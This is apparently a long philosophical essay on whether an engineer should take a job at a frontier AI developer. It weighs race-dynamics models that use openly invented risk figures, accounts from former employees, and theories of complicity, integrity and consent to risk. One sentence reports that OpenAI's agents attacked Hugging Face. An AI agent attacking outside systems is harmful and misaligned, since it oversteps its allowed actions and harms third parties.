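| Difference between r_B and r_A | A year lowers risk by 0.01 | A year lowers risk by 0.02 | A year lowers risk by 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | 15 days |
| 0.05 | 6 months | 3 months | 5 weeks |
| 0.15 | 18 months | 9 months | 3.6 months |

The engineer can reasonably think that Anthropic is somewhat more careful than OpenAI, but not that it is much more careful, so the bottom row is hard to defend for those two companies. The value of time is even less certain. In Gan's illustrative race, one more month for everyone would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent, which is a larger reduction than the invented figure of 0.02 for a whole year.

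The model so far assumes that B is equally careful whether it is winning or losing, but there is some evidence against that. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind tended to choose the faster, unsafe option more often. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. That experiment was only a game, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives an industrial example. Boeing was under pressure to catch up with Airbus when it hid the limitations of the 737 Max, and people died as a result. If A's progress frightened B into raising r_B by just one percentage point, to 0.16, the increase would cancel the benefit of raising w to 0.5.

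### Why a small part of the push has the same sign

This reasoning applies to an individual engineer's job as well as to the company's strategy, even if she would contribute very little. If she supplies a thousandth of A's next push, and her work has the same kind of effect as the rest of it, she causes about a thousandth of the result, which is still a harm if the push does harm overall.

Suppose the push raises w by ten points but loses two months. It lowers the total risk by about 0.0017, and her share of that is 0.0000017. With eight billion people alive, she can expect to save about 13,000 lives. If the same push loses four months, the risk rises by the same amount instead, and she can expect to cause about 13,000 deaths. Her thousandth of the lost time is an hour and a half in the first case and nearly three hours in the second. If an equally suitable person would have done four-fifths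 of her work anyway, her effect is a fifth as large but has the same sign.

The effect of the company's next advance matters here, not its whole record. A developer may do a lot of good by being close enough to the front that governments listen to it, and then do harm with each further month it gains. The engineer could be glad that Anthropic exists and still think its next training run should be smaller. She would then have a reason to refuse a pretraining job there, even if the company had made the world safer overall.

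Her own project could also differ from the average. A technique that lets A catch up with few resources, and that nobody copies, might raise w while barely changing the date. If A publishes an advance, that might change the date without affecting w. If she knows her work is unusual in one of these ways, she should judge it separately, though most people on a large pretraining team probably can't know that.

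A safety employee affects the risks themselves. Suppose A's push is harmful, as in the four-month case, and she contributes a tenth as much to it as the capabilities engineer does. That adds about 0.00000017 to the total risk. If her work also lowers r_A by 0.00001, then at w = 0.4 it removes 0.000004, more than 20 times as much, so she reduces the total risk even though the company's push increases it. Her work could instead do net harm if it mostly lets the company sell sooner and leaves r_A unchanged.

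Unlike capabilities work, safety work can also help when the other side wins. If A publishes a method that lowers both r_A and r_B by 0.01, the total risk falls by 0.01 whatever w is, which would offset six months of lost time. If A keeps the method secret, it helps only in the 40 per cent of cases where A wins.

### The case for a place at the frontier

Much of the argument for pushing the careful developer forward is about lowering r_A and r_B rather than winning. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, a company that stops at weak models can't study deception or long-term planning, because its models can't do either.

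This is a good reason to have access to strong models, but a weaker reason to be the first to build them. Outside researchers can study many models once they are on sale, and embedded evaluators can see some earlier. But outsiders mostly can't change how a developer trains its newest model and watch the effect. A company a few months behind the leader can run such experiments on models nearly as strong.

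The argument also makes joining now harder to justify. Amodei thinks extra time is worth far more now than it was in 2023. If he is right, an engineer who takes a pretraining job in December 2026 would be speeding up development when doing so does the most harm.

The other benefit is influence. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that Amodei hoped Anthropic's size would help him steer the industry. At the time, the company's annualised revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion in four months. A large company that already pays for safeguards gives legislators an example to cite when they hear that safeguards are unaffordable, which an academic or a former employee cannot do.

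Amodei's "Race to the Top" has several parts besides the messages he asks recruits to pass on. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Customers and journalists may start to ask rivals why they lack a practice that Anthropic has. Detailed public analyses of risk can help society oversee all developers better. He says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

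In the two-developer model, this kind of influence can reduce risk more than a better chance of winning does. If B copies enough from A to bring r_B down from 0.15 to 0.14, the total risk falls by 0.006 at w = 0.4. Raising w from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered it by only 0.005, before accounting for lost time.

But Amodei concedes in a footnote that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. So the engineer has to ask how much more influence the lead brings. Suppose A can reduce r_B to 0.14 from second place, with w at 0.4, and to 0.13 from first place, with w at 0.5. Total risk is then 0.124 from second place and 0.115 from first. Taking the lead is worth it if it shortens the time available by less than about five and a half months. If A has the same influence from either place, the limit returns to three months or slightly less. No one has measured how influence varies with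 rank, so a company that wants to lead can easily persuade itself that leading would bring much more influence.

Progress on safety can also encourage companies to race faster. In one of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if nobody changed pace. But the companies find racing less frightening and put more of their computing power into capabilities, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. The research is still clearly worth doing, but an employee who assumes the pace of the race won't change will overestimate its value.

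### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning and later led a research infrastructure team. He left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains that he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. His jobs there were in capabilities, so his experience is closer than Carlsmith's to the engineer's.

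He thinks Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company selects for altruistic people, and that it deserves a lot of credit for its recent sacrifices. But those people join because they believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, and he worries that this belief gives them an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Compromises that keep it ahead then become easier to justify, and he found that a decision that might let it fall behind had to clear a very high bar. By his account, Anthropic went from doubting whether it should do capabilities research at all, to staying near the frontier without accelerating it, to treating progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

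Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, described the same pattern when he resigned in September. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there and was staying, largely agreed. He said developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible companies.

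But two companies can both believe this. Suppose A and B each put the risk at 0.10 if they win and 0.15 if the other does. Each could make a push that would raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points and shorten the race by two months. Each calculates that its push would lower total risk by about 0.0017 if the other stood still. If both push, each sincerely trying to make the world safer, neither gains ground, the race is four months shorter, and total risk is about 0.007 higher.

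Zarkesh then argues that trusting only oneself hinders the agreement that would solve this. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by distrusting other developers. Its acceleration becomes harder to defend if it thinks better of OpenAI, so it has an incentive to remain distrustful. Any system for pacing the frontier will hurt some companies more than others, and each company will have respectable objections to the versions that hurt it. He doubts that Anthropic's staff could easily tell whether their own objections were based on the merits or on competitive interests.

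His main example is OpenAI's decision to publish figures showing how well its base models predict text and how fast they are improving. Companies normally guard these figures closely. He regards the disclosure as a conciliatory gesture and a possible basis for a shared limit. But he says the figures are a poor guide to how much harm a model can do after further training, and that OpenAI may prefer a limit based on them because it would do well under one.

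Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, in which both racing and restraint are stable, gives his argument some support. The firms' expectations of each other can then decide which one they get. A company that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race, and its rival can point to that as proof.

Still, Anthropic's motive for distrusting OpenAI doesn't show that the distrust is mistaken. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gives others some reason to worry. Anthropic has also been willing to cooperate in some ways. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the employees' call for tools to pace frontier development. Amodei has since asked for a speed limit that would bind his own company. But the employees asked only for the means to slow down later, so endorsing the letter required little of either company. A better test of Anthropic's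 willingness to cooperate would be whether it accepts a limit that suits OpenAI more than itself.

Zarkesh thinks the case for Anthropic no longer depends on a low opinion of its competitors, and that the company could do an unusual amount of good if it gave that opinion up. He doesn't conclude that it should close. Coxon is harsher, and Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes his view that rushing to solve alignment should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". If he is right about the burden of proof, a small advantage in a model with invented numbers is far from enough.

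Another complaint is that a careful developer sets a bad example. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira as saying of Anthropic that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but agreed that it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence. Shapira's point reverses the race to the top argument, since people may copy a respected company's decision to build AI more readily than its precautions.

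### What critics say happened before Anthropic

Some critics date the acceleration to the years when Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes Amodei's part in scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some colleagues wanted to enlarge the models gradually, but Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. He argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible without releasing the result immediately, so that it would have time to make the model safe before others caught up. In January 2020 several of Anthropic's future founders also published research, available to any competitor, showing how predictably language models improve with size, data and computing power.

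The response to GPT-3 undermines the idea that others were about to do the same. The model interested researchers at Google and Meta, but by Hao's account their executives mostly declined to pool computing power for a rival. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a vague goal. One critic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later, and assigns much of the responsibility to Amodei's circle.

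That guess is hard to check. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and had built conversational systems that it chose not to release. It might have moved without prompting in 2024, or in 2028. Most of these events also happened before Anthropic existed. The engineer can learn something from them about how Anthropic's leaders have reasoned, since "get ahead, then use the lead for safety" is an old idea of theirs and the lead didn't last. They are weaker evidence of what the company's next push would do.

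### Evidence that releases speed up rivals

ChatGPT is the clearest case of one company's release speeding up others, though it came from OpenAI rather than the kind of careful developer discussed here. Google's leaders treated its success as an emergency, gave large language models the resources they had previously refused, and later merged their two main AI groups. Investment in China and at Meta followed.

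Anthropic had a model in 2022 and chose not to release it, so that year also gives a rough idea of what one developer's restraint achieves. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that in mid-November an OpenAI executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks. The staff had spent the year preparing GPT-4, and some found the order confusing. Anthropic's restraint hadn't prevented the rush. If Anthropic contributed to it at all, it was because people expected it to compete, not because of anything it had released.

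More recent episodes are harder to interpret. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes what followed the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic overtook it a few days later with Claude Opus 5, and Google also released new models. No one can train a frontier model in a few days. Some commentators suspect that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but there is no public evidence of it. If they do, a rival's launch affects when a company releases a model much more than when it builds it. For someone worried about recursive self-improvement inside the companies, the date a model is built matters more.

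Slowing down hasn't had an obvious effect either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run. But Google must have trained those models earlier, and Amodei didn't announce the delay until 30 November. Any response from Google would show up in its 2027 models, if outsiders could detect it at all.

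Zarkesh says that Anthropic pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and that it sped up Chinese AI companies because they train on its models' outputs. He had spoken to hundreds of people since leaving, including many at other developers, so he may well know of decisions that outsiders don't, but he doesn't describe any in his letter. His claim about China has independent support from ChinaTalk, which estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't learn from American models.

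Theory doesn't settle how rivals would respond. In Gan's model, when one of three similar companies slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the commercial prize is large compared with what each company would be worth anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. When one company speeds up slightly, these responses reverse. Gan's main example falls exactly on the boundary between the two cases, where rivals don't respond to a small change. A larger slowdown by one company makes the others slow down somewhat, but it improves the industry's safety much less than a rule that binds all three.

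### Evidence that rivals copy safety practices

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments and outside researchers were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic doesn't get all the credit, but going first probably helped. Its example may also have made it easier for other companies to loosen their rules. By the summer of 2026 all these companies had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, and a company that wanted to do so could point to the most safety-minded developer doing the same.

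The embedded evaluators are a better case because, as Alberto reports, OpenAI matched Amodei's promise soon after he made it. By the end of September, six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated similar steps. But the accord has no penalties, and Gan notes that it sets no limit on speed. In his model, it therefore does not slow the race, although the audits might make the companies somewhat safer at the same pace.

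OpenAI's statement of 30 November probably isn't another example, despite its timing. According to UA.News, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared. Few companies could draft such a policy that quickly, so OpenAI had more likely been working on the question already. That fits Zarkesh's account of rivals with similar worries better than the idea that one company is leading the rest.

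So far rivals have copied documents and access for inspectors, which has slowed them little. There is no comparable example of one developer slowing a major training run because another did. In the model's terms, Anthropic can claim that it has lowered r_B by some amount, but not yet that its example has given anyone more time.

### When delay has victims too

The arithmetic so far omits the harm that many people think delay would do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If powerful AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, each month of delay would mean about 1.7 million more deaths.

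If each extra year lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, the same month of delay saves an expected 13 million of the eight billion people now alive. Delay saves more lives than it loses unless an extra year lowers the risk by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Some people think safety research is that unproductive, or that the danger is tiny, and they have a consistent case for speed. But an engineer who accepts premise 1 because she thinks extra time would help can't easily use the cures to justify hurrying. Counting future generations would make that even harder.

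Delay could also let a worse government take the lead. In early 2025, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei wanted the United States to stay two years ahead of China through export controls on chips and to use part of that lead to work on safeguards. If the two were level, he thought, neither could risk slowing down.

Adding a third party to the model shows when he would be right. Suppose an authoritarian state has a 5 per cent chance of winning the race, and a 40 per cent chance of causing a terrible outcome if it does, including through its use of the power it gains. If the average risk when another developer wins is 0.13, the total risk is 0.1435. If the other developers slow down by six months and the state's chance of winning rises to 7 per cent, the total falls to about 0.140. If they slow down by a year and the state's chance rises to 15 per cent, the total rises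 to about 0.154. Slowing down can therefore reduce the total risk if the developers keep some of their lead, but may not if they use it up.

Freedom Bunker reports that by the end of November 2026, Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, which left less time to slow down than he had hoped. The lead might grow if American companies slowed down, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Politics made an agreement between the two countries difficult. Alberto quotes Donald Trump's reply to the proposal for a slowdown, "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. But the two governments had set up a hotline for AI incidents.

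People who race because they fear a worse state can also help cause the disaster they want to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states would leave less time for alignment and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Officials who couldn't bear to lag behind might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control. Chinese officials can reason the same way about America, and the result is the same as when A and B both pushed.

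Even if the fear is justified, it is mostly a reason to want some American developer ahead of every Chinese one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all meet that condition. An engineer who helps Anthropic pass OpenAI has done nothing about China, and if she does it by advancing the frontier, she has also given Chinese developers a better model to learn from.

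## Complicity, integrity and the people put at risk

Even if the engineer still expects that her joining would make everyone slightly safer, that doesn't establish premise 5, which says that no moral constraint forbids the contribution. Joining could still be wrong because she would become an accomplice or betray her own convictions, or because other people would bear the risk without having agreed to it.

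### Taking part without making a difference

*Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a report of a talk by the legal philosopher, explains that a group can do terrible things even when no single member's participation changes the outcome. Kutz's best-known example is the firebombing of Dresden in February 1945, when so many aircrews took part that the city would have burned without any one of them. Such cases are a problem for the common assumption that people are responsible for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. Under that assumption, no airman would be responsible for any of the destruction.

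Kutz starts from intention instead. He holds that someone who intentionally does her part in a shared project is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference her part made. Kutz (2007) tests this idea in *Causeless complicity* with a New Zealand case. A man named Larkin overheard people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and, without telling them, went to keep watch outside. The court found the burglary was over before he arrived. Kutz argues that if Larkin had come in time, he would have been an accomplice, even though the burglars didn't know he was there and nothing he did affected them.

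Kutz was mainly thinking of the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda after 2001 defending brutal interrogations. He thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to sign off, but still regards them as tainted by the torture. The lawyers resemble the engineer more than the airmen do, since they were salaried professionals who made it easier to carry out a policy others had chosen.

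If the engineer takes a pretraining job, she will mean to do her part in building the next model. On Kutz's account, she is answerable for that model even if someone else would have taken the job. An interpretability researcher also means to do her part in the company's project, at least if she describes the project as building powerful AI safely, so she is answerable too, even if her own work reduces the danger. Being answerable means that she owes other people an explanation of why she took part, and perhaps some effort to put things right if the project goes badly, but it doesn't mean that she acted wrongly.

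Kutz's account is less clear about a cook in the office canteen, who may intend only to make lunch. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend Kutz's principle from intentional to knowing participation, which could include her. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* argues instead that someone can be complicit because her professional role depends on the principles that make up the organisation. That would probably exclude the cook, who could do the same job in a hospital, but not the pretraining researcher, whose role exists only because the company has decided to train larger models.

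Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that no one can be an accomplice without contributing causally. He thinks principals commit wrongs themselves, while accomplices bring wrongs about through principals. Someone who hires a hitman causes a death, but the hitman is the killer. On this view, someone whose help has no effect has only attempted to be an accomplice. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) gives a reason for requiring causation. When we hold someone to account for an event, we assume that her actions and intentions help explain why it happened, and without that assumption it is hard to see what holding her responsible would achieve.

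Gardner still has to explain the case of a friend who lends a burglar tools that the burglar could have managed without. He uses the example of an arms dealer who says that others would make the same sales if he didn't. Gardner replies that the dealer has added his own sales and prevented similar sales by his competitors. The dealer can't subtract one from the other, because he has to justify his own sales but not theirs. He can cite their sales in his defence only if he sold the arms in order to prevent them.

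Kutz thinks this makes causation too easy to find. A friend who persuades a murderer to wear a red shirt instead of a green one replaces one possible murder with a slightly different one, but does not contribute to the killing. Katz takes a position between the two, arguing that a shopper who buys from a company that does wrong can contribute causally to a harm that would have happened anyway.

The engineer would have something to answer for on either account, so she doesn't have to settle this dispute. Even after allowing for a good replacement, an average researcher in the earlier example brought progress forward by 21 minutes a year. Gardner's condition about motives matters more to her. Suppose someone takes a job because she has met the other candidate and thinks he would be careless. She can use him as a justification, but someone who would do the job equally well and takes it for the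 salary can't, even if she mentions him when her friends object.

Gardner's view is also compatible with premise 5. He thinks a person could be justified in committing almost any wrong if that were the only way to prevent many worse instances of it. His example is a kidnapper who will torture a hundred people unless his captive tortures one.

### How deeply each employee is involved

Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a way of comparing degrees of complicity. Their summary of this work, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong that causes it or could have helped to cause it. People who commit the wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility. People whose involvement has no causal effect may be behaving badly, but they aren't complicit. Unlike Kutz,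 Lepora and Goodin don't require a shared project, only that the person contributes knowingly.

Passages from their book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), list four things that determine how blameworthy an accomplice is: how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for contributing, how much she contributed, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula as

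blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

A person is responsible if she acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, both that she was contributing and that what she contributed to was wrong. If any of these conditions is missing, she is neither responsible nor to blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is therefore complicit but blameless. The size of a contribution depends on how essential it was, how close it came to the final harm, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the person helped make the plan.

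The scores below are invented. They assume that the developer is doing something wrong, with a badness of 10.

| Employee | Responsibility (0 to 1) | Contribution (0 to 1) | Shared purpose (0 to 10) | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining researcher | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Interpretability researcher | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Office cook | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.005 |

The interpretability researcher gets a small score for contribution because her findings may help the company build or sell better models. The cook gets half the full score for responsibility because she may have had little reason to think about what the company makes.

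Oddly, under the scores for responsibility, an engineer who accepts premise 1 is more to blame than a colleague who sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary, because she knows exactly what she is contributing to. Lepora and Goodin limit the advantage of not thinking about the danger by counting what a person could and should have found out. A researcher whose own chief executive publishes long essays about catastrophe therefore has little excuse for not knowing about it.

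The table may also understate the pretraining researcher's responsibility, because it treats her as an accomplice. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* classes a researcher who improves facial recognition as a contributor to later abuses, but classes consultants who set up a tracking database for an oppressive government as co-principals. The pretraining researcher is a co-principal, like the consultants, if the wrong is training a dangerous model, but only a contributor if the wrong is the leaders' decision to race. The interpretability researcher doesn't train the model, so she is at most an accomplice in either case.

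The company may be doing no wrong for its employees to be complicit in. Someone who thinks every developer should stop, but that this company shouldn't stop alone, may believe the company acts rightly given what its rivals are doing. The wrong would then be what the industry does together. Gardner accepts that a group can be the principal wrongdoer and its members accomplices. In that case the engineer would be involved at any frontier developer, and her choice of employer would affect only how much harm she was involved in.

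The formula also omits any harm that the accomplice prevents, which Lepora and Goodin consider separately, using examples from humanitarian work. Aid workers who supply a warlord may be choosing a lesser evil if people would otherwise starve, but Lepora and Goodin think they should still admit that it is an evil. By this standard, the pretraining researcher might be justified despite her score of 5, but she couldn't claim that her private opposition to the race kept her from taking part in it.

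### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theologians had distinguished accomplices by their intentions for centuries before Kutz. In the tradition associated with Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century bishop, a person cooperates formally if she intends the wrong she helps with, and this is never permissible. She cooperates materially if she helps without intending the wrong, which can be permissible if her own act is innocent and she has a good enough reason. She needs a better reason when the wrong is worse or her help is closer to it. Theologians usually treat someone who takes part in the wrongful act itself almost as severely as someone who intends it.

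Their standard example is a servant who holds the ladder while his master climbs through a window to violate a young woman. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that the servant commits no mortal sin if he helps for fear of losing his job. Keeping a job did not justify helping so closely with so serious a wrong.

Whether the engineer cooperates formally or only materially depends on what she intends, so wishing the race would stop doesn't make her cooperation merely material. A pretraining researcher intends to make the model more capable. Even if she does this only to keep a careful developer ahead, greater capability is her means to that end, and people intend their means. So if building the system is itself wrong, she cooperates formally. A security engineer at the same company need not intend to help it carry on, even if she foresees that her work will. The cook's help is so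 remote that wanting her wages is enough to justify it.

This test has the advantage of clearing the cook without any calculation, but its verdict depends on how the wrong is described. If the wrong is "exposing people to needless danger", a pretraining researcher who thinks she is reducing the danger doesn't intend the wrong, and her cooperation becomes material. People can therefore argue for whichever description gives the verdict they prefer.

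### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a contemporary who has no scruples and will probably push the research along harder. He is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

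Williams thinks utilitarians must tell George to take the job and must regard this as obvious, and he thinks they are wrong. He rejects what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that a person who knowingly allows a worse outcome is responsible for it, even if somebody else brings it about. On this view, George's career depends on another man's character. George should refuse the job if the zealous chemist had found work elsewhere, but since the chemist hasn't, George should spend his days developing weapons he hates.

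Williams argues that some projects are commitments around which a person has built his life, such as the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. Utilitarians count George's commitment as one satisfaction among everyone's, and expect him to give it up when that would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams calls this "an attack on his integrity", meaning the connection between what a man does and what he takes most seriously. Adding George's likely unhappiness to the calculation doesn't answer the objection. If taking the job is right, his bad feelings about it are irrational from a utilitarian point of view, while George himself regards them as a sign that the work is wrong.

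Williams did not think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other example, soldiers in South America have lined up twenty villagers to be shot, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. He thinks the cases may differ partly because Jim's villagers are real people standing in front of him. They are also begging him to accept. The engineer's case is somewhere between the two. The people she might save are mostly alive now, but they are not lined up to be shot, and many of those who have spoken up, including the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, want the work prohibited.

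Consequentialists have answered Williams in at least two ways. Peter Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), separated what makes an act right from how a person should think. A sensible consequentialist can love her friends or hold to a cause without calculating, provided she would change her way of life if it did more harm than good. People with firm commitments may do more good over a lifetime than people who calculate constantly. On this view, George may be right to remain someone who can't bring himself to make weapons, even though refusing this particular job is wrong. Williams's supporters can fairly object that the refusal is still wrong under this theory.

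Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, uses Williams's appeal to integrity against him. She argues that any integrity worth having commits people to extremely demanding obligations in the world as it is, even on Williams's account of morality. If George opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, he has a reason to slow the laboratory down, and refusing the job fits badly with his cause if it leads to better weapons. *Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* disputes the broader conclusion, denying that the duty to rescue a particular person in immediate danger shows that people have equally demanding duties to humanity in general. But Ashford's point about George seems right if he is committed to a world without such weapons. It has less force if he is committed to never making them himself, and many people who oppose weapons have both commitments.

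Neither reply helps the engineer much. The case for George taking the laboratory job is that he would do the work less keenly than the other man, whereas she would probably speed up pretraining. A utilitarian who would tell George to accept needs a different argument for telling her to accept, such as that her employer will use its lead well. The job most like George's is one in which caring about the danger makes her better at the work she was hired for, as it can in a safety job.

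The engineer's commitment may also differ from George's. George wants nobody to make chemical weapons at any time, whereas Amodei and many others who want to slow AI down also want people to build it eventually. An engineer committed to safe AI can work on interpretability without compromising that commitment. But someone who has spent years arguing that nobody should build superintelligence yet, and then works on making pretraining more efficient, faces the conflict Williams described.

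People tend to think they may do what somebody else has actually done. Williams dismissed this effect because he thought George was too obscure to set a precedent, but a well-known safety researcher who joins a developer could set one. Williams also pointed out that a precedent changes the calculation only when people follow it by mistake, in situations that differ from the original. An engineer who cites Carlsmith's decision when she takes a job scaling up models is making that mistake, since he went to Anthropic to work on how Claude should behave.

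### People who have not agreed to the risk

Complicity and integrity both concern how the work affects the engineer morally. The people who might die because of her work have a different complaint: nobody asked for their consent to the risk.

People impose risks on strangers every day without asking, as drivers do to everyone they pass. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), suggests that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this standard, because most people who face the danger also use the roads, and drivers must carry insurance and obey speed limits. The AI race would have trouble meeting it. A few companies set the pace, their investors collect most of the profits, and nobody could be compensated after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

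If the engineer can't claim that people have accepted the risk, she may appeal to a lesser-evil justification, which allows a normally wrong act if it prevents a sufficiently greater harm. The usual example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers who write about such cases, including Helen Frowe, generally hold that because people have a right not to be killed, the harm prevented must be much greater than the harm done, and there must be no less harmful way to prevent it. Many people accept killing one person to save five when the death is a side effect, but hardly anyone would divert the trolley to kill 95 people and save 108.

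In *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018), Frowe also argues that a bystander who has such a justification must ordinarily act on it, unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice from her. The argument for joining is meant to show only that the engineer may take the job. But if the job is permissible because of a lesser-evil justification, and Frowe is right, the engineer ordinarily has a duty to take it unless she would have to sacrifice too much. Anyone who finds it absurd that a person could have a duty to do pretraining research has a reason to doubt that the justification applies.

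The two-developer model gives an idea of how large her margin is. In the favourable version, where the careful developer's push loses two months, an engineer who supplies a thousandth of that push could expect to save about 13,000 lives net. In the one case in ten where the push changes the winner, the careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while its rival would have had a 15 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the careful developer causes a catastrophe that its rival would have avoided 8.5 per cent of the time (0.10 × 0.85), and avoids one that its rival would have caused 13.5 per cent of the time (0.90 × 0.15). The lost two months add another third of a percentage point to the total risk.

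The table gives the results for that engineer and for an interpretability researcher. The researcher adds a tenth as much to the push but also lowers the careful developer's own risk by 0.00001, as in the last section.

| | Expected deaths caused | Expected deaths prevented | Prevented for each one caused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining researcher | 95,000 | 108,000 | 1.1 |
| Interpretability researcher | 9,500 | 43,000 | 4.5 |

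The ratio for the pretraining researcher improves if both developers would tend to fail for the same reasons. If the careful developer fails only where its rival would also have failed, her work causes about 27,000 deaths, all through the lost time, and prevents 40,000, which is still only 1.5 prevented for each one caused. All the inputs are invented, but the difference between the two jobs doesn't depend much on the exact values. Helping a better company win prevents only slightly more harm than it causes, while good safety work prevents harm without causing nearly as much.

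The engineer has a good reply to this. Diverting the trolley kills one person to save others, but her work endangers and protects the same people. If she takes the job, each person alive has a slightly lower chance of dying in a catastrophe. Similarly, a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient to reduce his risk of death from 13 per cent to 12.8 per cent, even though such operations kill some patients who would otherwise have lived. The surgeon isn't expected to save five patients for each one she kills.

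But the surgeon may act on her own judgement only because the patient can't answer. If he were awake and refused, she would have to leave him alone even if she were right about the odds. The public can answer, and some people would accept great danger for a cure, while others want the whole project stopped. Neither an employee nor her company has the authority to decide for them. The surgeon's standard is easiest to defend for work that hardly anyone at risk would refuse, such as preventing thieves from stealing a model. Objectors can reasonably insist on the stricter standard for pretraining.

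### Helping to create the danger

A lesser-evil justification for racing usually cites the danger from rivals, which the developer may have helped to create. Suppose a man starts a fire on his land and then has to knock down a neighbour's barn to stop it reaching a school. He should knock the barn down, and he probably has a stronger duty to do so than anyone else because the fire is his fault. But he can't claim that everything he did was justified, and he couldn't have cited the coming emergency as a reason to light the fire. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, a draft statute that many American states have drawn on, someone who recklessly brought about an emergency can't use it as a defence to an offence that requires only recklessness.

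The people who have run a developer for years may be in this man's position, to whatever extent their releases pushed rivals to go faster. An engineer who joins in December 2026 is not, because she had nothing to do with those releases. She can cite the danger that rivals already posed when she arrived. After a year, though, some of the pressure will come from models she helped to build, and she can't count that part in her favour. Suppose that one percentage point of the rival's 15 per cent risk comes from panic at her own company's progress. If she leaves that point out, the next push lowers the total risk by about 0.0007 instead of 0.0017, which removes more than half of her justification.

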